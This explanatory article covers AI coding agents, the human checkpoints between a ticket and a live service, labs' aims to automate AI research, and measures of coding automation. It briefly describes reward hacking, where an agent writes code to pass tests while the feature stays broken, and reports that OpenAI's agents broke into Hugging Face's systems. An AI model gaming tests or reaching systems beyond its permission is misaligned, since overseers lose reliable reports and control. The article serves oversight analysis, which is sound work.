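# Automated software engineering as a goal of AI labs, and what it means for safety and oversight

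## What is automated software engineering?

Automated software engineering is the use of AI systems to do the work of people who build and maintain software. Programmers have long automated parts of their job. A compiler, for example, translates the code they write into instructions a machine can run. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, have extended this automation to writing the code. Since 2025, AI companies have also sold products in which a model runs the program it has written, reads the errors and tries to fix them. Two of the best known are OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Both companies use these products to write their own software, which at Anthropic includes software for developing the next Claude.

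### Coding and software engineering

Programming, or coding, means writing a program. Software engineering also includes the other work needed for people to rely on that program for years: deciding what to build, designing it, testing it, checking it, releasing it, keeping it running and repairing it when it fails. *Software Engineering at Google* describes software engineering as "programming integrated over time". Code may have to last a few minutes or several decades. A script that runs once can depend on a lucky accident, but a program used for a decade has to keep working as the hardware and software underneath it change, and as its users come to depend on behaviour that nobody promised them.

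In the book's example, a program stores five words in a structure that doesn't guarantee their order, then prints them. Given enough users, someone will write a program that relies on the order in which the words happen to come out, and that program will break when a later version changes that order. Both programs passed their tests when they were written, and foreseeing the later breakage is engineering work.

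*Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* (Gu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) lists writing new code as only one of the field's tasks. Others include restructuring working code, translating it into another programming language, making it faster, designing tests, writing documentation, reviewing other people's changes and proving mathematically that a program meets its specification (a statement of what the program is supposed to do). Some of these tasks are huge. Banks and other firms still run more than 220 billion lines of COBOL, an old business language that fewer and fewer people know, and many keep it because moving to a modern language would be so large and risky a project.

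Gu and his co-authors also grade AI tools by how much work they leave to the person. The least autonomous tools fill in small snippets of a program that a person is writing. The most autonomous work out which changes the software needs, make and test them, and turn to a person only when they have to or for a final check. Even so, the authors' goal for the field is for people to keep deciding what to build and how to settle the hard trade-offs. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) proposes a practical test of whether an organisation's people and agents can together take a change from intention to working service "without creating more validation work than it removes".

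### How a coding agent works

A language model by itself only produces text. A coding agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can read files, edit code, run programs and react to the results. An ordinary program, which developers call the harness, carries out these actions for the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in OpenAI's Codex. The harness first assembles a prompt, a text that contains the user's request, standing instructions and a list of the available tools. The model then produces either a final message to the user or a request for a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the command, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the prompt back to the model. This can happen hundreds of times before the model produces a final message.

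Suppose an agent is asked to fix some failing tests. A test is a small program that runs part of the main program and checks the result. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives a typical sequence: the agent runs the tests to see which ones fail, reads the error messages, finds and reads the relevant files, edits them and runs the tests again. If a test still fails, the new error message goes into the prompt and the model tries again. Once the tests pass, the agent can open a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes to be reviewed before they are merged, or accepted into the shared codebase.

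The loop has weaknesses that matter to anyone supervising it. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long job the harness replaces the earlier conversation with a summary. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from the beginning may be lost. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it so that the user can undo the edit, but these copies can't reverse actions on outside systems such as databases or live services. Protection against those actions comes from deciding beforehand what the agent may do. In Claude Code's manual mode, a person approves each file edit and command. Current versions normally start in a mode where a classifier (an automated system that sorts actions by risk) checks most actions and blocks dangerous ones without asking anyone.

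Automated software engineering has developed quickly. Early tools such as GitHub Copilot completed the line or block a programmer was typing, and from 2023 programmers also copied short pieces of code from chatbots. Claude Code appeared as a research preview in February 2025. Willison (2026), a veteran programmer who helped create the Django web framework, calls this the "killer moment" in *My fireside chat about agentic engineering at the Pragmatic Summit*. He dates a second jump to November 2025, after which he no longer wondered whether a routine request would work. The Codex of 2025 worked alone for up to 30 minutes, according to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Codex Team*. By February 2026, Lopopolo (2026) reported in *Harness engineering* that single runs at OpenAI lasted more than six hours, often while the engineers slept. Agents now also direct other agents. *Una especificación de código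 abierto para la orquestación de Codex* (Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock, 2026) describes Symphony, a system that assigns an agent to every open task on a team's list and restarts any agent that stalls. An agent can also split a large job into smaller ones for others to pick up. On GitHub, the main site where programmers share code, agents now start more than 40 percent of pull requests, according to company figures in Under30CEO's *Agentic Coding Boom*.

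### From ticket to live service

Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* gives fixing a broken export button as an example of a task for a newcomer. If the button belonged to an online bookkeeping service, a customer might write in to complain that it does nothing. The complaint would become a ticket, an entry in the team's list of work. On a conventional team, people would exercise judgment at eight points before the customer had a working button.

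1. Choosing the task. A team leader decides whether this bug deserves attention this week, ahead of everything else on the list.
2. Stating the requirement. Somebody works out what "fixed" would mean. Must the export include deleted invoices? How long may a customer have to wait for it?
3. Approving the design. It turns out that exports of large accounts run out of time. The team could raise the time limit, or it could prepare the file in the background and email the customer a link. The second option costs more and changes what customers see, so a senior engineer makes the choice.
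4. Writing. An engineer writes the code, and settles dozens of small matters that the design left open.
5. Testing. The engineer decides what to try: an empty account, an enormous one, a company name in Chinese characters. Tests catch only the kinds of failure that somebody thought of.
6. Reviewing. A colleague who did not write the change reads the pull request. Could the emailed link show one customer's books to another? The colleague sends the change back or approves it, and approval leads to the merge.
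7. Releasing. Merged code is not yet in customers' hands. Somebody decides when to put it into the live service, and whether a small group of customers should get it first.
8. Watching the live system. Engineers follow error counts and complaints, judge whether a rise is noise or a fault, and withdraw the change if they have to.

Coding agents can already write code and do much of the testing, and Lopopolo gives the fullest account of this. Starting in August 2025, a team at OpenAI that grew from three engineers to seven built an internal product without typing any of its code by hand. After five months, the product had about a million lines of code, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Given a single prompt, the agent could reproduce a reported bug, record a video of the failure, write a fix, use the application to confirm that the fix worked, record a second video, open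 a pull request, answer comments on it and merge it. It turned to a person only when judgment was needed.

This is OpenAI's description of its own product, and the conditions were favorable. The team started from an empty codebase, and the users were hundreds of employees plus a few outside testers. Lopopolo cautions that the result depends on tools and structure built for that codebase and that nobody should assume it carries over without a similar investment. At least the writing of code has shifted to AI elsewhere too, as Anthropic attributes more than 80 percent of the code it merges to Claude.

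Some companies already use agents for much of their code review. On Lopopolo's team, people could review pull requests but didn't have to, and separate agents did nearly all the reviewing. OpenAI said in December 2025 that Codex reviews every pull request inside the company, and at Anthropic an automated reviewer reads proposed changes before they merge. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that in a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 47 percent said their organisations rely on agents to review the code those agents wrote. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey. These figures don't show how often a person also reads the change, but some people certainly do, since Anthropic names human review as a new bottleneck in its own work. At the extreme, the AI team at StrongDM, a security company, works by the rule that nobody writes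 or reads code. Willison calls this "wildly irresponsible" but thinks it is worth studying closely.

After the merge the evidence thins out. Agents can prepare a release and see it through the automated checks, but vendors still present the decision as a human one: OpenAI advertises Codex to engineering teams with the promise that engineers "stay in control of what ships". Users seem to want it that way. In a survey by Gearset, which sells release tools to teams that build on Salesforce's business software, trust in AI stood at 82 percent for building and 58 percent for releasing, according to an article by the firm's own head of product, TechRadar's *How far can AI coding agents go independently?*

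In one case involving a live system at Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of model-training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines and a little background text, and in about two hours it traced the crashes to one obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix. The company estimates this would have taken a person two to three days. An engineer, not Claude, had noticed the problem and decided to assign an agent to it.

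At the points at the start of the list, agents mostly make proposals. Symphony's agents file new tickets when they come across slow code or a better design, and they draft plans for large changes. People decide which tickets to schedule and whether a plan is good enough. Kotliarskyi and colleagues also still work directly with an agent on ambiguous problems. Lopopolo's engineers likewise set the priorities and turned users' complaints into criteria that the agent's work had to meet. Anthropic finds that its staff must give Claude a goal but no longer a method. It sees a large remaining gap in Claude's ability to choose goals, which takes the kind of judgment a senior engineer needs to decide what the team should build next quarter.

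### Oversight, alignment and misalignment

Each of the eight points is also a chance for a person to notice that something has gone wrong. Oversight is people's ability to know what an AI system has done, to judge it, and to correct or stop it. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) asked 17 experienced developers how they oversee coding agents. The developers set limits before the agent starts, plan with it, watch it as it runs, and review the result. They settled for efficient oversight, and some took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Most of the developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and all were frequent users, so less experienced developers may well oversee agents less effectively.

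Delegating more work can make some of these checks harder. Before Symphony, OpenAI's engineers could comfortably follow three to five agents at a time. Handing over whole tickets removed that limit, but Kotliarskyi and colleagues acknowledge that they could no longer steer an agent mid-job and that some results missed the goal entirely. They responded with more automated tests and clearer instructions. Steering seemed to help in a 2025 Microsoft study cited in *Beyond Code Generation*, in which 19 developers used an agent to tackle 33 real software problems. Those who worked with it step by step did better than those who handed over the whole problem at once. Models have improved a good deal since then, so the advantage may be smaller today.

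How much oversight a team needs depends partly on what it expects to go wrong. An agent that forgets about empty accounts when it repairs the export button has made a mistake that a person could also make. An agent might instead write code that recognises the test and returns exactly the file needed to pass, while the customer's button stays broken. Researchers call this reward hacking, and developers can encourage it unintentionally when they train models on whether their code passes tests. Reward hacking is a form of misalignment, which means that a model pursues goals or uses methods that its developers and users did not intend. A model is aligned when both its goals and its methods are the ones they intended. A reviewer who expects honest mistakes may miss code designed to get past review.

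The stakes are higher when the software being built is the next AI model. Anthropic considers a future in which AI systems design and build their own successors, which then do the same, a process called recursive self-improvement. The company says this has not happened and is not inevitable. If it did happen, the rare misalignment in today's models could compound with each generation, in Anthropic's words "growing more frequent but less understood", until people lost control.

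It is therefore an open question whether AI systems can take over all eight points, including choosing what to build and deciding whether a change is fit to release. If they can, it is also unclear what people would lose once nobody has to understand a change before it goes live.

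## Why have AI labs made coding a main goal?

AI companies sell coding agents to programmers, and the biggest of them also hope that systems able to write and run code will take over much of AI research. OpenAI has given dates for when it hopes this will happen. News coverage often mixes such goals with chief executives' predictions about how soon AI will write nearly all code. It helps to separate the two, because the goals show what a company is working on even if the predictions turn out to be wrong.

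### What the labs are aiming for

OpenAI has focused heavily on coding partly because it wants to automate research, according to The Information's report on an October 2025 livestream. In that livestream, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. He described these aims as the "core thrust" of its research program, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. By March 2026, the automated researcher was the company's "North Star" for the next few years. Heaven (2026), in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, pictures "a whole research lab in a data center". Arnett (2026), writing about the same interview,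 adds that OpenAI sees Codex as an early version of this researcher.

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had its research intern, which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and graded the result. The definition is also fairly lenient. Because it allows for human direction, the system can meet it even though more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed someone to step in at least once. The researcher planned for 2028 would be a much bigger step. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes it as a system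 that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision.

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was delegating a growing share of AI development to Claude. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26 to sell shares to the public, uses the phrase "closing the loop" for a cycle in which each version of Claude helps build the next. According to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026), Anthropic says Claude already helps with experiments, training data, safety audits, and writing and reviewing code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads this cycle as the core of Anthropic's business plan and takes the company to be claiming that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to close the loop.

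Google's aims are known mostly through leaked memos from its co-founder, Sergey Brin. In early 2025, he told the team behind Gemini, Google's main AI model, to become the world's most efficient coders and AI scientists "by using our own A.I.", according to 9to5Google. In a later memo quoted by TechRadar, he wrote that Google must "turn our models into primary developers". He also wanted Google to force every Gemini engineer to use its internal agents for complex tasks. The Verge's *Sergey Brin said Google needs to catch up to Anthropic* adds that he apparently sees better coding as a step toward AI that can improve itself. A source quoted by Euronext says Brin pushed Google to put resources into recursive self-improvement. These reports are good evidence of what Brin wants from his engineers, but weaker evidence of what Google as a company has committed to.

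### The labs' own reservations

In the post announcing its research intern, OpenAI admitted that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI" (recursive self-improvement). It doesn't assume it should pursue rapid self-improvement, and it warns that safety work may not keep pace. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it tightened its controls.

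Pachocki published an essay, *An Alien Mind*, alongside the announcement. Kahn reports that Pachocki argued no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. But Pachocki also thought the best argument for training much smarter models quickly was the need to build defensive systems. Kahn calls this reasoning circular. The two positions are compatible only if the defenses are ready before the dangers arrive, and nobody knows whether they will be.

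Anthropic also warned, in an amended prospectus of November 2, that it might soon reach its own threshold for sharply accelerated AI-driven progress. According to IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), the warning is based on internal measurements and on what Anthropic expects of its next models, and the company says no current model has reached the threshold. Anthropic also admitted that it had previously been slow to notice that its research had sped up. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company doesn't currently expect to be able to let Claude design new frontier models safely without meaningful human oversight. In June, the company expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers did so in a way that everyone could verify. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic won't slow down alone.

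### How the executives' forecasts turned out

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known forecast about coding in March 2025. He predicted at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve months.

The forecast of 90 percent was wrong for the industry as a whole. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, cites a January 2026 study in *Science*, which found that AI wrote about 29 percent of the Python functions (named blocks of code in a popular programming language) that US programmers put on GitHub. The study covers one language on one site, but the gap between 29 and 90 percent is too large for that to explain. Nolan also quotes Microsoft's figure of about 30 percent, but its chief executive gave that figure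 in April 2025, only a month after the forecast, so it is weak evidence of whether the forecast came true.

Amodei's forecast came much closer to being true inside Anthropic. In January 2026, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, while an Anthropic spokesperson put the share at 70 to 90 percent. The company's May figure of more than 80 percent covers only code merged for production, and its leaders estimated 90 percent or more with scripts and experimental code included. The prospectus gives a September figure of over 90 percent of code contributions, although Infobae points out that Anthropic doesn't define a contribution. So even at the company best placed to fulfil the forecast, the clearest claim of 90 percent is for a month a full year after the deadline.

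Amodei made a broader forecast at Davos in January 2026, saying the industry might be six to twelve months away from AI doing most or all of software engineering from start to finish. The six-month mark, July 2026, passed without this happening, and the twelve-month mark is January 2027. Weeks before the July date, Anthropic reported that Claude still had a large gap in its ability to choose goals and that human review was slowing the company's work.

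In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made a vaguer prediction on Joe Rogan's podcast, that Meta and its competitors would probably have an AI that year able to work as a mid-level engineer. Whether that came true depends almost entirely on how much of an engineer's job you count.

### Scoring code without a human judge

One technical reason AI labs focus on coding is that computers can score code automatically. Developers improve models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts, a program or person scores each one, and training makes higher-scoring behavior more likely. This takes an enormous number of scores. Having people score essays or business plans is slow and expensive, and they often disagree. A computer can run tests on code and produce a score in seconds or minutes.

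Suppose the engineers at the bookkeeping service repaired their export button last year. Their repository, which holds the codebase and a record of its past changes, still contains the broken code, the fix, and the tests added with it. A lab could turn these into a training task.

1. Restore the code to its state just before the fix, and remove the later history so that the model can't look up the answer.
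2. Hide the new tests.
3. Give the model the customer's complaint and let it work in the usual loop, with whatever tests it can see.
4. When the model finishes, put the hidden tests back and run them all. The new tests check that the button works. The old ones check that nothing else broke.
5. Give the attempt a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 if any fails.

The lab then has to turn rewards into changes in the model. One common method, group relative policy optimization, compares several attempts at the same task. Say the model makes eight attempts and two of them pass. The mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards are spread around the mean, is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each attempt's score is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation:

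- a pass scores (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73
- a failure scores (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

Training then adjusts the model to make the steps it took in the two passing attempts more likely and the steps in the six failures less likely. The size of each adjustment depends on the attempt's score. The adjustments balance because the two passes at +1.73 total about +3.46 and the six failures at −0.58 total about −3.46.

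If a share *p* of the attempts pass, each pass scores √((1 − *p*)/*p*). A single pass among eight attempts scores about +2.65, while each of seven passes scores only +0.38, so the model learns most from rare successes. If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. Labs therefore need tasks that the model can solve some of the time, and harder ones as it improves.

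Nobody has to read any of the eight attempts, which saves human labor but also limits the method. A long attempt may contain hundreds of steps that all share one score, so training also strengthens a bad step in an attempt that happened to pass. Gaps in the tests also leave room for reward hacking. The leading labs don't publish the details of their training and may well use more elaborate scoring. But the basic setup is familiar from SWE-bench, a standard benchmark for coding agents, which gives a model a real codebase and bug report and runs the project's own tests on its fix.

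### Plenty of material, and a job done on a computer

Labs need a steady supply of tasks, and programmers have published their work, with its history, for decades. Few other professions have left such a detailed public record of problems and their solutions. According to Anthropic, GitHub received roughly one billion commits, or saved sets of changes, in 2025 and was receiving 275 million a week by mid-2026, a pace of about 14 billion a year. But only some of these projects have good tests, and Anthropic links the surge to AI-written code, so a growing share of the new material comes from models.

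Software engineering also happens almost entirely on a computer. An agent can read the same files and error messages as an engineer and use the same tools, all as text. A lab can copy a codebase a thousand times, run a thousand attempts at once and delete the ones that go wrong. In medicine, by contrast, Anthropic notes that no amount of intelligence can reveal what a drug does over decades of use until those decades have passed.

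Part of software engineering does lie outside the computer. Nobody can write the hidden tests until someone has settled with customers what "fixed" means.

### Customers pay for coding agents

Coding has also made money quickly. Claude Code's annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) passed $1 billion in November 2025 and $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to the investment firm InterCapital. PitchBook (2026) credits Claude Code with 54 percent of the business market for AI coding. That percentage deserves some caution because AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* traces it to a November 2025 survey of 495 US business decision-makers by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic.

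Anthropic's revenue was $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, which credits the company's early focus on coding with drawing in business customers. By the end of September, revenue for 2026 had reached $33.2 billion. These totals include every use of Claude, but Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* attributes much of the growth to businesses that use it to write software and handle office work. The number of organizations paying Anthropic at least $100,000 a year rose about twelvefold in one year, to almost 12,000.

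Agents are especially lucrative for Anthropic because many customers pay by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. Asking a chatbot a question may use a few hundred tokens, but an agent working for hours uses far more because the model rereads the growing prompt at every turn.

By mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using models so much that it would have cost more than $600 a day at the prices outside developers pay. Over 250 working days, that would come to more than $150,000, comparable to an engineer's salary. Few customers spend nearly that much per employee, but the potential for such spending helps explain why labs value a product that can run all day.

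The income pays for more computing power, which the labs need to train models and serve customers. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs were about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 and 55 percent of revenue a year later, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. A company that spends billions on research has good reason to favor a skill that customers already want to buy.

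### The labs are their own customers

A lab employs thousands of people who write software, so it can test a coding agent on its own staff before selling it. Claude Code began this way. Cherny told Nolan that his team tried a new kind of coding tool internally and that it "just immediately took off". His team later built Cowork, a version for people who don't program, in about a week and a half, largely with Claude Code.

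Staff who use an agent all day notice its failures early, and the lab can see from their sessions where it struggles. Anthropic measures how often its engineers correct Claude or take over a task, and OpenAI tracks how often its agents succeed on researchers' requests. If the agent helps, the company's engineers get more done and the company has a better product to sell.

OpenAI's use of agents has grown quickly. Until June 2026, agents in its research organization ran for fewer hours than its people worked. By mid-August, they were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. But an hour of an agent's work isn't equal in value to an hour of a researcher's, and OpenAI cautions that its measurements are preliminary. Staff at an AI lab are unusual users because they have cheap access to the newest models and work with the people who built them, so an agent that suits them may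 not work as well for a bank with forty-year-old code.

### Code as an input to AI research

The last reason, and the most important for safety, is that a better coding agent can help build the model that will power the next one. AI researchers spend much of their time on software. According to OpenAI, improving one of its models involves designing the change, writing evaluations to measure it, building the infrastructure to test it at scale, catching bugs during training and fitting the successful ideas into the main training run. Nearly all of this involves code. How much faster better coding agents make research is less clear, because people and computing power can still hold up the rest of the process.

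OpenAI sorted the output of its researchers' agents to see what work the researchers delegate. It used a classification from Epoch AI, a research institute, that divides AI development into deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. In January 2026, code for research and infrastructure dominated the output. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring experiments. One team stopped holding its help sessions for researchers because so few people came.

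OpenAI hopes to use the same skills for safety. It argues that an automated researcher could also do alignment research and help build defenses against dangerous AI agents. Competition is another reason. If Mowshowitz reads the prospectus correctly, Anthropic believes that a lab will fall behind if its rivals' models help build their successors and its own don't.

### Does skill at coding carry over to judgment?

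Hidden tests reward a model for solving a problem that someone else has chosen. They can't show whether the problem was worth solving, whether an odd result deserves another month of work, or when to abandon an approach. A lab might train a superb programmer this way without getting any closer to a system that could run a research program. Anthropic says it is "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods can produce the judgment this requires.

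Some of the evidence fits the objection. In August, high-level planning was still a minimal part of what OpenAI's agents produced, although this could also mean that researchers prefer to do the planning themselves. Cabot Wealth's *Anthropic’s S-1*, an investment newsletter, examined the customer case studies in the prospectus and found impressive results in software, cybersecurity and the life sciences but poor ones in most other fields. A company presumably picks its most flattering examples, so the weak ones are stronger evidence, though they may reflect how recently those industries began using AI.

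Anthropic's main reply is that AI research needs fewer major insights than people imagine. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is already good at much of that. Even if Claude never learns to choose problems well, people who focus on choosing them could direct far more work than before.

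Anthropic also has some evidence that Claude's research judgment is improving. It took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had gone off course. It showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the answers. In November 2025 the best model beat the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time, and by April 2026 a newer model did so 64 percent of the time. But Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when the researcher's choice could be improved on. On 127 others where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time.

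So Claude may be getting good at avoiding wrong turns while still falling well short of a researcher who is working at their best. Choosing the next step in an investigation is also a smaller decision than choosing what to investigate. If judgment doesn't carry over, coding agents will still sell and take work off researchers' hands, but the automated researcher of March 2028 would be in doubt.

### Are these goals mainly for investors?

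A sceptic might say that labs talk about AI that builds better AI mostly to raise money, and the timing invites that suspicion. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic set terms for a share sale of up to $64.4 billion, with another $26 billion to come from business partners, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). At the top of the price range, the company would be worth about $1.02 trillion. It has also committed to about $900 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, so it needs investors to believe in very large future gains.

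The claim that Claude writes over 90 percent of Anthropic's code appears in the same prospectus, where it also serves to advertise Claude Code. Infobae notes that Anthropic admits nobody outside the company has verified several of its operating figures. The numbers also vary a lot depending on how the company counts. In June, Anthropic said its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and cautioned that this almost certainly overstated the real gain in productivity. In the prospectus, the average engineer's daily contribution for July through September is more than 45 times the 2024 level. A few engineers who produce huge amounts can raise the average far above the typical engineer's output, and the company may also have counted different things.

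Several points count against the sceptic's view. OpenAI and Google's Brin were pressing staff toward these goals well before Anthropic's share sale, and Brin did so in memos he didn't write for investors. The revenue from coding is real. US securities law makes a company liable for material misstatements in a prospectus, so Anthropic has a reason to be careful there that it doesn't have in a blog post. The prospectus is also more restrained than one would expect if Anthropic wanted to impress investors with frightening power. Mowshowitz complains that it plays down the dangers of AI to make Anthropic sound like a normal company.

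The labs have sometimes accepted delays, too. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic put off training a powerful model because of security concerns, and OpenAI had its two-week pause. These decisions may have set the labs back less than they seem to. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August, the computing power devoted to models of that class fell by a further 59.2 percent in a week, but researchers moved enough work to other models to offset about 85 percent of the drop.

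The labs probably believe in these goals and also profit from announcing them. The wish to attract investors would not explain well why engineers hand most of their daily work to agents, but it is a good reason to distrust percentages that a company defines, measures and publishes itself.

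## What would count as full automation of coding?

People judge how close coding is to full automation by at least four measures: the share of code that AI writes, whether a company would rather lose its engineers or its AI, the length of the tasks a model can finish, and the thresholds in the labs' own safety policies. A company can meet some of these measures while failing others. For example, even if an auditor confirmed that Claude writes more than 90 percent of Anthropic's code, that would not show whether Anthropic could manage without its engineers.

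### The share of code written by AI

AI's share of code is the amount AI wrote divided by the total. This is easy to compute but can be inflated. Suppose an engineer writes 1,000 lines a month, and agents start adding 99,000 lines of tests and routine code. AI's share is now 99 percent, but the engineer has as much work as before, or more if they have to read what the agents wrote.

The share of code that agents write can also mislead when they take over the programming. Suppose the online bookkeeping service has let all its engineers go except one. She writes 1 percent of the code and spends the rest of her week deciding what the program should do, such as whether a refunded invoice counts toward this year's tax total, or which of two contradictory promises to customers to keep. The agents can implement either answer in minutes, but the right one depends on contracts, past dealings with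 the tax office and what the firm is willing to defend. If she left, the service would keep releasing code, and customers' accountants would be the first to notice wrong totals. Because the firm still needs her for these decisions, it hasn't fully automated coding, and it still wouldn't have if agents wrote 100 percent of the code.

Something similar has happened at OpenAI, where the team that typed none of its product's code still added engineers.

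Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, shows how the remaining work limits the overall speed-up. If agents almost instantly do the work that takes up a fraction *f* of a job's time, the whole job gets faster by a factor of about 1/(1 − *f*). Say a ticket takes ten hours, four of them spent writing code. Agents that write all the code cut it to about six hours, a speed-up of 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.67.

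Thomas Kwa applies the formula to AI research in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a February 2026 research note from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. He roughly guesses that AI had automated 25 to 50 percent of the work of developing AI by January 2026, which would make that work 1.33 to 2 times as fast. That same month, the head of Claude Code claimed a figure of nearly 100 percent for Anthropic's code. They could both be right, because writing code is only part of the work of developing AI.

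In Kwa's model, automation approaches 100 percent but never reaches it. The formula gives a speed-up of 10 at 90 percent, 100 at 99 percent and 1,000 at 99.9 percent, as long as nothing else holds the work back. So automation could transform a lab without being complete, and two labs that both round their figure to "99 percent" could have very different speed-ups.

### The Automated Coder

The AI Futures Project, the research group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts a milestone called the Automated Coder. An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

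The original scenario used an earlier milestone, the "superhuman coder", an AI that could do the coding involved in AI research as well as the best human engineer, but faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies. Researchers could test for it, at least in principle, by giving the AI and the engineer the same tasks. The newer definition is based on what the company would choose, and I think it is better, mainly because it covers work that nobody thought to list as a coding task. The bookkeeping firm fails the layoff test because it could keep operating, though badly, with its last engineer and no AI, but would soon send out false accounts if it kept the AI and laid her off. An AI can also pass without matching the best engineer at everything, if its speed makes up for its weaknesses.

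The layoff test also has problems, because no company is likely to run the experiment. Its managers would have to guess the result, and outsiders would have to guess what the managers think.

The test also shows only which of two losses is larger, not how large either one is. Suppose a lab makes 100 improvements a month with engineers and agents together, 40 with agents alone and 10 with engineers alone. It would rather lose the engineers, so it passes, although dismissing them would cut its output by 60 percent. A second lab makes 100 improvements with both, 95 with agents alone and 96 with engineers alone. It would rather lose the agents, so it fails, although dismissing every engineer would cut its output by only 5 percent.

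Job titles also make the milestone ambiguous. If OpenAI gave engineers who type no code the title "product manager", it could lay off "all its software engineers" without losing anyone. The milestone also doesn't cover all of AI research. According to Kwa, the AI Futures Project's model treats research taste, the skill of choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue, separately from coding. A lab could therefore reach the Automated Coder milestone and still depend on its researchers.

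### Time horizon

A time horizon can be measured without asking a company anything. It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR finds it in three steps:

1. Skilled people do a set of software tasks, and METR records how long they take. For some tasks it estimates the time instead.
2. The model attempts the same tasks, and METR records which attempts succeed.
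3. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

If *h* is the 50 percent horizon and *t* is the length of a task, the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's old suite of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 289 minutes at 50 percent and 27 minutes at 80 percent. Those two values fix the whole curve. An 80 percent chance means odds of 4 to 1, so (289/27)ᵏ = 4, which makes *k* about 0.585. For a 16-hour task, or 960 minutes, (960/289) to the power 0.585 is about 2.02, and the chance of success is 1/3.02, or about 33 percent.

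A model with a horizon of just under five hours would still finish about one in three tasks that take a person two working days. On the same curve, each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by about a third. Success also rises slowly as tasks get shorter, so the model's 99 percent horizon is only about seven seconds. That figure is so far from the middle of the curve that it depends more on the curve's assumed shape than on anything METR observed.

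Whether an 80 percent success rate is good enough depends on what happens to the failures. If ten steps must all succeed, and each independently succeeds 80 percent of the time, the whole chain succeeds about 11 percent of the time (0.8¹⁰). For the chain to succeed 80 percent of the time, each step would have to succeed about 97.8 percent of the time.

An agent's chance of completing a long task can be much higher than the product of its chances on the short steps. Ten 27-minute steps make a 270-minute task, and Opus 4.5's curve gives it about a 51 percent chance on a task of that length, not the 11 percent found by multiplying. An agent can notice and repair its early mistakes, and some long tasks are easy throughout. The 11 percent applies when each result passes to the next stage without any person or program catching errors. A company that removed its engineers from all eight points between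 a ticket and a live service would have to make sure that something else caught errors between stages.

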